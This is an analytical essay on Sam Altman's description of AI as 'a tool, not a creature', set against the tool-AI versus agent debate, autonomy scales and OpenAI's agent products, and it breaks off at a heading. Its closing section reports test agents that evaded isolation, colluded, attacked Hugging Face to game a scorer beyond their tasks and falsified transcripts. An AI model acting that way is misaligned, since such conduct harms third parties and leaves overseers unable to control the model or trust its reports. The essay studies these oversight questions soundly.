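# Sam Altman's Description of AI as "a Tool, Not a Creature"

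## What Altman said, and the reasons he gave

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT lets users chat with such a model, which OpenAI trains further on people's ratings of its answers to make it useful in conversation. It is fluent enough that many users speak of it as "him" or "her". Altman thought this was a mistake, and through 2023, most prominently on the day he testified to the US Senate, he said that people should think of GPT-4 as a tool and not as a creature.

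Altman never defined "creature". The word can suggest something that is aware, has its own goals, acts independently or deserves moral concern, and he could deny one of these without denying the others. He also used the contrast sometimes to describe a product and sometimes to tell people how to talk about AI. So it matters what he was asked each time and exactly how he answered.

### The statements of 2023

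Altman expressed the idea before he used the phrase. In January 2023, Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter, interviewed him. *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot says the worst-case scenario* (Jackson, 2023) reports that she asked him for the best and worst cases for AI. He said the best was hard even to imagine and the worst was "lights out for all of us", a line that *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both* (Bove, 2023) carried in its headline. In the short term, he worried more about somebody accidentally misusing a very powerful system. "It's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil," he said, adding that the older AI safety thinkers revealed a lot about themselves when they described what such a machine would be like. He used neither "tool" nor "creature" in that answer, but he already attributed the near-term danger to people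 and their mistakes. He also said it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety work.

Two months later, in the days after GPT-4's release, Altman spoke with the podcast host Lex Fridman. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4* contains his fullest discussion of the distinction. Fridman asked what Altman would want to ask the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the range of human abilities) and offered him a choice of pronouns for it. Altman said he had "never felt any pronoun other than it" for any of OpenAI's systems and was curious why most people felt otherwise. Fridman included himself among them: "I anthropomorphize aggressively." To anthropomorphize is to attribute human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that may lack them. Altman replied that it was really important to educate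 people "that this is a tool and not a creature".

Fridman partly agreed, but he expected society to make room for creatures as well as tools, with a hard line between the two. Altman replied that he was happy for people to think and talk about something as a creature if it is one, "but I think it is dangerous to project creatureness onto a tool." His answer left room for an AI that really is a creature, but he did not say how anyone would recognize one.

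Why dangerous? Fridman suggested that projecting creatureness onto a tool could make it more usable, if the designers were open about it. Altman granted that some interface features might work that way and still wanted to be careful. Fridman then supplied a reason for care himself: the more creature-like a system is, the more it can manipulate its user emotionally. Altman's reply began "Or just", and went on to something plainer. People might believe that the system is doing something it is not doing, or "rely on it for something that it's not capable of". The manipulation argument sits so close to his own that it is easy to credit him with it, but it is Fridman's. (Altman did worry about manipulation. He told the Senate in May that the models' ability to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns. There he had disinformation and elections in mind, and said nothing about users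 who mistake a program for a creature.)

Altman did not turn this view into a rule about products. When Fridman raised romantic relationships with GPT, Altman said that companion AIs did not interest him personally but that he understood why others wanted them. He predicted pets and robot companions running on GPT-4, and conceded that he might love his own GPT-4 robot dog. A little later he imagined an AGI helping to search for alien civilizations, and said it might need to email people and ask them to run experiments or build a space probe. The AGI would then be setting tasks for people to carry out. Altman was speculating rather than describing a plan, but the example suggests that "this" in "this is a tool" meant GPT-4 and related models, not everything OpenAI hoped to build.

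Earlier in the same conversation, Altman had used the word "tool" in talking about responsibility. Fridman asked whether GPT or humans should decide what GPT does with scientific findings that might feed hatred. Altman answered that OpenAI is responsible for the tools it puts into the world, and that "the tools themselves can't have responsibility in the way I understand it." He expected the tool to cause harm as well as tremendous benefit. He concluded that the people who made the product must take the blame because the product can't, which is nearly the opposite of what a company might mean if it called its product a mere tool to avoid responsibility for what customers do with it.

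The phrase reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces the transcript. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal said Altman might have had jobs in mind, named job losses as his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman responded about jobs, saying it was important to "understand and think about GPT-4 as a tool, not a creature". He said people easily get confused about this, and called GPT-4 "a tool that people have a great deal of control over". He added that it is good at "tasks, not jobs", though he also expected it to automate some jobs away entirely and to create better ones.

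Altman gave the best-known version of the phrase in reply to the milder half of Blumenthal's question. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI testifying alongside Altman, noticed this and told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment, and that Altman had not said what it was. Blumenthal invited a response, and Altman said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

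Altman said "creature" once that morning, in his spoken remarks. His written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), used "tools" throughout and never "creature". The closest he came to the contrast in writing was calling the systems "still human-directed", meaning that they try to follow their users' instructions. He gave this as a reason why OpenAI could not foresee every abuse, so he treated human direction as a source of risk too. He also mentioned that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4's ability to carry out "certain autonomous actions". Ordinary tools don't need such a test, and OpenAI was evidently unsure enough about whether GPT-4 could act independently to have it checked before release.

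Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, also described AI as a tool but recommended a different approach to regulation. She told the senators that "AI is just a tool", compared it to a wrench, and concluded that Congress should regulate particular uses and leave the technology itself alone. Altman called his products tools but asked for an agency to license the most capable models before release.

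Later that day reporters on Capitol Hill asked Altman how quickly AI could become "self-aware" if Congress failed to regulate it. According to Fox News, he replied that there was a huge amount of speculation on that question and that it was very important to "keep talking about this as a tool, not a creature", because the temptation to anthropomorphize is so strong. He understood the anxiety but thought it "the wrong frame". In that reply he addressed how to talk about AI, but did not say whether or when a future system could become self-aware. Asked separately for examples of "scary AI", he named a system that could design new pathogens and one that could hack into computers, neither of which would need to be aware of anything.

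By November 2023, Altman spoke as if the question were settled. According to a New York Times article reprinted by Artdaily, he told more than 300 artists and art lovers in an abandoned warehouse in Oakland, California, that there had been a real moment of fear over whether AI was "a tool we have built or a creature we have built". He said people now saw "a new set of tools". The digital artist Android Jones replied that many artists were still very angry about image generators, which had reduced the value of their work. That complaint applies whether people see AI as a tool or a creature. Altman conceded that artists would face more competition, but predicted that people would want human-made art even more.

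### The Advocate and Tucker Carlson

In an early 2024 interview with the magazine The Advocate, *Sam Altman on AI, queerness, and being grateful for the journey*, Altman said the biggest misconception about AI was confusion over whether it is a tool or a creature. A creature makes a better film plot, he said, but "If you use ChatGPT, it's clearly a tool." He added that tools also carry risks, "of a different shape". He went further than he had in 2023 by saying "I think it's great that what we're building is like a tool", because people with better tools do surprising and valuable things. His examples were tutoring, medical advice, creative work and programming.

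Altman had not defined "creature", and others were by now adding their own meanings to the word. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Sees AI As A Powerful Tool* explained the misconception as the belief in a creature "with its own consciousness", though Altman had not mentioned consciousness in his answer.

The latest of these statements, from September 2025, is also the most specific about what the systems lack. Tucker Carlson, the television commentator turned podcaster, opened by saying that AI systems seem to reason and make independent judgments, and asked whether they were alive. In Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*, Altman answers that they are not alive and don't seem alive to him. "They don't do anything unless you ask," he said. He added that they lack "a sense of agency or autonomy" and that the illusion of life fades as one uses them more.

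Carlson, who had just watched a demonstration and thought he saw a spark of life, pressed Altman. Altman admitted to holding two ideas at once. Everything the system does comes from a big computer multiplying huge matrices of numbers very quickly, but using it feels like more than using "a really fancy calculator", and it surprises him in ways that the arithmetic would not suggest. He presented the second idea as his own experience and drew no conclusion from it about the machine. Much later in the interview, Carlson proposed that a machine wiser than people would displace them from the center of the world. Altman expected it to feel like a very smart computer that gives advice, which people sometimes take or ignore. He said many users already think ChatGPT is smarter than they are at almost everything, but "they're still making the decisions."

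That last remark comes close to what safety researchers have called "tool AI" since 2012, a system that works out options and leaves a person to act on them. But Altman was speaking in a year when OpenAI had begun to sell agents, which take many steps on their own after a single request. "Unless you ask" is still true of an agent, but it is much less clear whether the person who asked still makes the decisions.

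### Four reasons

Altman gave different reasons to different audiences, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

Altman told Fridman that people who take a program for a creature will expect things of it that it cannot do. This worry is sensible, but it covers only part of the problem of misplaced reliance. At the Senate hearing, Altman called users "pretty sophisticated" about the models' mistakes, but worried that people will apply less and less of their own judgment to the output as the models improve. Calling AI a tool will not help with this, because people can stop checking answers that are usually right without mistaking the program for a creature.

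With the reporters, in Oakland and in The Advocate, Altman was mostly trying to calm a fear. Some fears depend on picturing AI as a creature, above all the fear that a machine will become aware and turn on its makers. Others don't, and Altman held several of those himself, including fears about pathogens and hacking. His argument works better as advice on what to fear than as a reason to be less afraid, since a system can do great damage pursuing a badly chosen goal without becoming aware or evil.

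Altman told the senators that GPT-4 is a tool because its users control what it does, and so largely choose its effects. He applied this to liability when he told Senator Dick Durbin that companies bear a lot of responsibility for the tools they release, "but tool users do as well". He had not made that qualification when he spoke to Fridman in March. His argument is incomplete as an answer about jobs, because the person with a great deal of control over GPT-4 may be the employer rather than the person whose job disappears.

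Altman's final reason is the value of better tools, which he mentioned to the senators and described most warmly in The Advocate. This is a reason to want AI to be a tool, but it isn't evidence that AI is one.

### Three claims in one phrase

"A tool, not a creature" can express at least three claims, and Altman's statements support them very unevenly.

Altman's *factual claim* is that a given system is a tool and not a creature. He made it about GPT-4 to Fridman and to the Senate, and about ChatGPT in The Advocate. He mostly asserted it, but he did give two reasons. He told the Senate that users have control over the system, and he told Carlson that it does nothing without a request. Both reasons describe how particular products behaved at the time, and a later product could behave differently.

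The *claim about language* is that people should talk and think about AI as a tool, because other talk misleads them. Altman's reply to the reporters is almost entirely about language, and so is his wish to "educate people" in the Fridman interview. The Senate sentence combines the two claims, because "understand" assumes that GPT-4 is a tool and "think about" recommends treating it as one. Altman told Fridman he was happy for people to call a real creature a creature, so his advice on language depends on what the system actually is. If some future system turned out to be a creature, his argument implies that people should stop calling it a tool.

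The *design claim* is that AI should be built so that it is and remains a tool. The 2023 record contains little evidence that Altman made this claim. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that "these are tools that humans use to make human judgments", that human judgment must not be taken away, and that nobody should be prosecuted on the output of an AI system. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI could let a drone pick its own target, Altman said that it could, but that "we shouldn't allow that". These are limits on what police and armies may do with AI, and a developer could respect both while building something very unlike a tool. If anything, his relaxed talk of robot pets and companions suggests he was open to AI that is not just a tool.

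The closest Altman came to a promise was his remark in The Advocate that it is "great" that what OpenAI is building is like a tool. Christian, writing for the technology site Futurism in *Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Is Building AI "Creatures"*, found the passage hard to parse because Altman called ChatGPT a tool, stopped short of saying the same of AI in general, and then implied it of OpenAI's work as a whole. Even if he did mean all of OpenAI's work, he said only that he was pleased it was like a tool and did not commit to keeping it that way. OpenAI could therefore go on to sell something that was no longer a tool without breaking any promise he made in these remarks.

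## What "tool" and "creature" mean, and how they differ from "tool AI" and "agent"

Altman did not define "creature". The word can suggest at least five properties: awareness, goals of its own, independent action, moral status (having interests that matter for their own sake) and behavior that its makers cannot predict. Frankenstein's monster, whom Mary Shelley's novel calls a creature, is an example of the last, because his maker did not foresee what he would do.

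### Five properties that come apart

A healthy dog has all of these properties to some degree, which is probably why people use one word for them. But they can occur separately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Such a person is aware, has goals and has full moral status. A stock-trading program is roughly the opposite. It places orders within microseconds without a person approving them, and hardly anyone thinks it is aware.

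"Goals of its own" is the hardest of the five to define. A chess program favors winning over losing, so it has a goal in some sense, but its programmers chose that goal. A system can also be given a goal and adopt subgoals that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues worry most about this possibility, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. In their scenarios, the system doesn't have to be malicious or aware.

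Unpredictability is weak evidence that something is a creature, since even a roulette wheel's makers can't predict where the ball will land. But it matters a great deal for safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systems that pursue outcomes their developers never intended, and abilities that emerge sooner than experts expect. Both problems can occur whether or not the system is conscious.

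The scores below are rough judgments about typical cases. Philosophers disagree about how AI systems should score on awareness and moral status, but the comparison with tool AI doesn't depend on those two columns.

| Case | Awareness | Goals of its own | Independent action | Moral status | Behavior its makers cannot predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map program | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
| GPT-4 answering one question | Probably not | Weak, if any | No | Probably not | Often |
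| Companion chatbot | Probably not | Appears to, in character | Little | Probably not | Often |
| Coding agent left to work for a day | Probably not | Chooses its own subgoals | Yes | Probably not | Often |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |

Of the four programs, the companion chatbot probably seems the most creature-like to its user, because it talks about feelings and remembers birthdays. People who judge programs by that impression will tend to worry about the wrong one, because the coding agent may have almost no personality but is the one that can delete a company's files overnight.

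### Karnofsky's tool and agent

AI safety researchers had been using "tool" in a narrower sense for a decade before Altman's testimony. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) is the main source of that sense. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to make superhuman AI safe by finding a goal it could safely pursue. Even if 100 experts had checked the argument for a system's safety, he put the chance of disaster at over 90% once somebody switched it on, because nobody would have tested the theory first. He preferred a "tool", a system that doesn't pursue goals in the world at all.

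His definition has two steps, and tools and agents share the first. Given a fixed set of data $D$, the program works out which action $A$ would maximize some quantity $P$:

$$A = \arg\max_{a} P(a; D)$$

A tool then shows $A$ to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that score well, while an agent carries out $A$.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. Suppose a driver wants to get to the airport. The possible actions are routes, $D$ is the map plus current traffic, and $P$ is higher for quicker routes. The program estimates 34 minutes by the highway, 37 by the ring road and 45 through town. As a tool, it displays the highway route and lists the others. The driver can take the ring road instead, or ask for routes without tolls and get a new ranking. If the same program were connected to a self-driving car and set off by the highway without waiting for approval, it would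 be an agent. The calculation is the same in both cases, and so is the program's level of awareness, which is presumably none.

The tool should be safer because the driver can refuse its route, but Karnofsky had a further reason. The program maximizes only in the first step. Nothing in the second step rewards it for getting its route accepted, so it has no incentive to mislead the driver. He called it a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything. He thought most software could run this way. For example, IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead.

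Some people had objected that a tool may need more data to score its options, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool can treat its data $D$ as fixed and recommend ways to extend it. He added that people could drop particular review steps once experience had shown that they worked as intended. This is a sensible way to run a system, but it can gradually turn a tool into an agent as people remove more of the approval steps.

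GPT-4 fits the definition only loosely. It produces text without computing a best action for a stated $P$, and its programmers can't identify where in the network planning ends and reporting begins. It resembles a tool in a chat window because a person has to act on what it writes. This resemblance depends on how someone has connected the model, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

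### Plans that people cannot check

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disputed Karnofsky's assumption that calculating the best action is a harmless step. He argued that no program can examine every possible plan for a hard problem, so the plan it finds depends on how it searches as well as on $P$. To beat humanity at difficult problems, the program would have to do original research and write new programs, so "calculate the best action" would include a great deal of activity that nobody has reviewed.

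A tool's report to the user may be too long to read or impossible for people to check. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but a full explanation of the move would be a search tree with billions of lines of play. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, people would have to take the explanation on faith, because they cannot work out for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

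If the designers respond by scoring plans for how well the user understands them, the program selects its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program reports that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If the designers score only the outcome, a false explanation could score well by leading the user to a result that the program counts as good. Yudkowsky concluded that "Just make suggestions" is "just more English" until somebody turns it into a program.

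*Tools want to become agents* takes the worry about planning further. It points out that the AI itself may be the user's best resource, so the best plan a tool can find may be to let the AI act, and the tool could recommend this honestly.

People can often test a plan they don't understand, and this is the best answer to Yudkowsky. A laboratory can make the protein and try it on cells, and a simple program can check a formal proof that no mathematician could follow. Karnofsky had asked for this kind of trial and feedback. Testing works much less well for plans that people can try only once, such as a war strategy, and mistakes in these plans may do the most harm. As for the patient, Karnofsky's tool was never supposed to score its explanations by their effects, though he did not show how to build a very capable system that reliably doesn't. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that tool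 mode is hard to specify, but he does not show that it is as dangerous as agent mode, since a person who reads a bad plan still has some chance of rejecting it.

### Why people might choose agents anyway

Even a safe tool protects nobody if everyone switches to agents. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that they will, because agents are both more useful and more intelligent. (Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous essayist.)

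The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, and the software doing the rest becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. It can never run more than twice as fast, however good the software gets, and a competitor who removes the overseer has no such limit. The overseer may not be adding much by then either. Chess players who teamed up with programs once improved the programs' play, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

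Gwern also uses Karnofsky's example of Google Maps against him. Drivers ask for directions in order to follow them, and when enough do, they change the traffic that the program is predicting. The drivers become "appendages" of the tool, so its formal inability to act matters less than it seemed to.

On intelligence, Gwern observes that a system learns faster if it can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think. He adds a short proof that the best agent can do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also concerns only performance, and an agent that could behave as a tool may not do so when it matters.

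Karnofsky had already replied to a version of the economic argument, in which rival developers build agents to gain power quickly. He thought this called for security measures to stop them. That seems right as far as it goes, because a prediction about what people will buy doesn't show that they should be allowed to buy it. Airlines, for example, still carry two pilots. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue. His claim about intelligence now looks weaker, or at least needs qualifying. GPT-4 and its predecessors acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing any experiments. Yet Gwern noticed that GPT-3, trained this way, could imitate agents very well. Learning to predict text gave these models a lot of intelligence without agency, along with the ability to act like an agent when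 a prompt called for it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, and that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. If so, a developer who wants a tool has to design the AI to be one.

### Scientist AI: a tool by design

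The most developed current attempt is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025. They break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the range of actions open to a system), each of which comes in degrees. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers of lost control, so removing one would prevent most of those dangers. Their design keeps the intelligence, tries to eliminate goal-directedness and limits the system's actions to stating probabilities.

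It does this with a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. For a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$,

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

where each theory $T$ counts for more if it fits the data well and is short to state. Suppose two theories do equally well, and one predicts that a certain action will kill people while the other predicts that it is harmless. Ordinary training may settle on either. The averaged answer is a 50% chance of deaths, which is enough reason not to proceed.

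*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the part that states the probabilities, called the Predictor. The training data must separate "this author wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the system treats human goals and lies as facts to explain and does not copy them. Training must also never reward a prediction for what happens after someone hears it. This addresses the problem of the patient, because a prediction of death would earn no reward from the suicide that followed.

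Bengio and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most $C \times R$. Here $R$ is the largest fraction of possible Predictors that fit the data equally well and would be dangerous, before training favors any of them, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply this fraction. With invented numbers, if one in a billion is dangerous and training can raise that a thousandfold, the risk is at most one in a million. They argue, but do not prove, that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is modest because training has no signal that favors harm. They have not yet supplied a finished method for labeling the data, and the bound does not cover misuse or unintentional mistakes.

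It also doesn't keep the Predictor from becoming part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out each answer and feed back the results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and they want the Predictor to help guard against it by estimating the harm from each proposed action. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and a separate layer compares the Predictor's forecasts with safety thresholds before allowing it.

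This is a complete design claim, and Altman made little of one by comparison. Bengio and colleagues use similar words when they hope that the degree of agency can separate "the dangerous competitor and the useful tool", but they also specify what to leave out of the system and how to train it, so a critic can check whether a given system qualifies. ChatGPT would not qualify. They say that a model that only predicts text is not goal-directed but that training it on people's ratings typically makes it so, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT that way. Altman could call ChatGPT a tool because it did what people asked, but Bengio and colleagues see training a system to please people as part of the problem.

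### What a system is and what it does

Altman's contrast is about what a system is, while the safety debate's distinction between "tool AI" and "agent" is about what it does, so a system's place in one doesn't determine its place in the other. A human travel adviser is a creature, but she works in Karnofsky's tool mode, because she recommends a route and her client decides. A coding agent is probably not aware of anything, and in that sense is not a creature, but it isn't a tool AI either, because it edits and runs programs itself.

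An AI that is not a creature is therefore not necessarily safe in the way Karnofsky hoped tool AI would be. Software can cause serious harm even when people correctly understand that it has no feelings. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour when its software sent out a flood of unintended orders.

Altman could reply that he did talk about conduct when he cited users' control and said that the systems do nothing "unless you ask". If "creature" means something that acts independently, then denying that a system is a creature is relevant to safety. But the denial then doesn't support the more reassuring idea that AI is not the kind of thing to fear. "Unless you ask" is also a weaker condition than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky wanted a person to decide on the action after seeing the plan, and a single request at the start of the day doesn't meet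 that condition.

### Levels of autonomy

Approvals can disappear one at a time, so a scale describes the change better than a choice between tool and agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as separate from the agent's capability. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while a far more capable one may consult its user before every step.

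Each of the five levels is named for the user's role. The examples all use the same model, software and request, which comes from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and asks the agent for search terms or summaries. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. The collaborator might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. At level 3 the agent does the planning and most of the work, and the user is a *consultant*, who comments on the plan and the sources but can't take control directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires consent. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who has an activity log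 and an emergency off switch and receives a finished report.

Karnofsky's tool belongs at or near level 1. Feng and colleagues placed Operator, a 2025 OpenAI product that uses a web browser for its user, at level 2. They mainly argue that companies can choose the level, so a company can build a more capable model without removing the user. Gwern would expect competition to force most companies toward higher levels, and the scale does not prevent that.

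The scale measures users' involvement, which is not quite the same as their control. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and start agreeing to everything, and that an agent may fail to recognize which actions are serious enough to ask about. They add that a level 4 agent that needs only one easy approval to do something risky is about as dangerous as a level 5 agent that needs none. Altman's statement to Carlson that users are "still making the decisions" describes level 1 well, but at level 4 users make only the decisions that the agent brings to them.

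## OpenAI's agents as a test of the description

Altman told the Senate that GPT-4 was a tool partly because people have "a great deal of control" over it. In May 2023 this was mostly true of ChatGPT, since a person read each answer and decided what to do with it. OpenAI has since sold products that do more and more work between human decisions. Its announcements are fairly specific about which decisions the user still makes.

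### From plugins to agents

The change began before Altman testified. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. The user chose which plugins to switch on, and the model decided when to call one and what to send it. OpenAI warned in the announcement that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions. Four days before the hearing, it began offering them to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers. "A great deal of control" was still a fair description, because a plugin usually did one thing and the user saw the result immediately.

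OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. The user described a task, such as ordering groceries, and Operator chose the clicks and keystrokes to carry it out in a web browser. It handed the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details, and it was supposed to ask for the user's approval before placing an order or sending an email. The user therefore kept the decisions that OpenAI expected to matter most, provided the model recognized them.

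Deep research followed in February. The user asks a question, answers a few requests for clarification and waits 5 to 30 minutes. During that time the system decides what to search for, reads the results and writes a report with citations. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, because the user decides what to do with the report. But the system also decides what to leave out, and the user can't easily check that.

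OpenAI released its Codex coding agent on 16 May 2025, two years after the hearing. A programmer assigns a task, and Codex edits files and runs tests in an isolated copy of the project. At launch, it had no internet access while it worked, and its changes reached the real project only after the programmer accepted them. This gives the programmer strong control, because they decide after seeing the finished work. That control probably weakens when one programmer runs many tasks at once, which OpenAI advertised as an advantage.

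ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined the browser with deep research and could also read a user's email. It asked permission before consequential actions, and the user could interrupt it or take over. On the day of the release, Altman posted that he would describe it to his family as experimental. His example of a risky request was telling the agent to deal with the night's emails without asking any follow-up questions. A user who makes that request gives up most of the approvals without any change to the software.

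In September 2025, about two weeks after the Carlson interview, OpenAI introduced Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that chooses topics from a user's chats and calendar and researches them overnight. The user agrees to the feature but doesn't ask for specific research. Little can go wrong because Pulse mostly reads, but Altman's statement "They don't do anything unless you ask" no longer described ChatGPT accurately.

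By late 2026 OpenAI was using "agent" as an ordinary product category. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, under "aligned cybersecurity agents". Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, an agent should fill in the details of an incomplete instruction itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October update moved the rule on side effects from the highest level of authority, which users cannot override, to a level they can.

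OpenAI's products are part of a wider shift from systems that read to systems that act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 pieces of software that agents can call on, published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the most common connection standard. The field also calls this software "tools", so in its vocabulary the AI now uses tools. Stein sorted the software by whether it lets an agent read data, analyze it or change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The last group's share of use rose from 27% to 65%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose software that lets an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

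These shares are estimates from downloads, and Stein could not observe whether anyone's agent used what they downloaded. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the figures are much weaker evidence about medicine or law. They also measure what agents can access, not how closely people supervise them. For example, a coding agent can ask before every edit, or its user can let it edit without asking.

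### From tool to co-worker

While Altman was calling GPT-4 a tool, he was also describing its successors as workers. A New York magazine profile from September 2023 quotes him defining AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". In "Reflections", a blog post from January 2025, he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. In the next sentence he praised "putting great tools in the hands of people", evidently seeing no conflict between the two descriptions.

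There may not be one if "workforce" refers only to output. But an employer, unlike a carpenter using a hammer, states a goal and relies on the worker to interpret it sensibly, report honestly and stop when told to. In another post, from February 2025, Altman asked readers to imagine a coding agent as a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker" that needs a lot of supervision, and then to imagine a million of them. No company has enough senior engineers to supervise a million juniors closely, so other software would have to do most of the supervision, or most of it would not happen.

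In October 2025 Altman announced a more ambitious goal, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described this as a system that can carry out larger research projects autonomously. Altman had told the senators that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", and a research project is much closer to a job. This doesn't contradict what he said about GPT-4, but it makes the design claim hard to attribute to him. A company that wanted its AI to remain a tool would probably not choose this goal, or would at least explain which decisions people would keep.

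### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account.

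OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that started the communication had mistakenly been given unsolvable tasks, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. METR also concluded that the agents were wrong about the scorer and were trying to get around a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

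This is strong evidence against "a great deal of control", at least for these agents in this setting. OpenAI had built the models, written the instructions and set up the computers, but still did not get the behavior it asked for. Altman's test for Carlson doesn't support the description either, because although the agents did nothing until somebody asked, nobody asked for an attack on another company. The supervisors also couldn't fully rely on the record afterwards, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

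How far this applies to the products on sale is less certain. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. They were also taking a hacking test, which rewards behavior that most customers never request. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. So the break-in shows that such a failure can happen on a large scale, but not how often customers should expect smaller ones. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the break-in "a major warning shot".

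The incident provides no evidence about whether the agents were aware. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" and "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the others. This looks like excitement, but language models learn from human writing, where people greet discoveries this way, so the agent would probably have written the same words whether or not it felt anything. The agents' coordination is no better evidence, because ordinary computers on a network also divide up work. Of the five properties that "creature" can suggest, the agents displayed independent action, subgoals that nobody gave them and behavior that their makers did not predict. The incident provides no evidence about the other two, awareness and moral status.

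The attack does pose a problem for the claim about language. METR's explanation depends on what the agents "believed" about the scorer and what they were trying to achieve, and it is hard to see how anyone could explain the attack without such words. Saying that the software malfunctioned would be accurate but would not help an engineer prevent another attack. People can describe a system as having beliefs and goals, in the limited sense that this helps predict its behavior, without supposing that it has feelings. Altman's advice against treating AI as a creature is still reasonable if it means not assuming that AI has feelings, but it would do harm if it discouraged people from describing AI in terms of beliefs and goals.

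### Who answers for the attack

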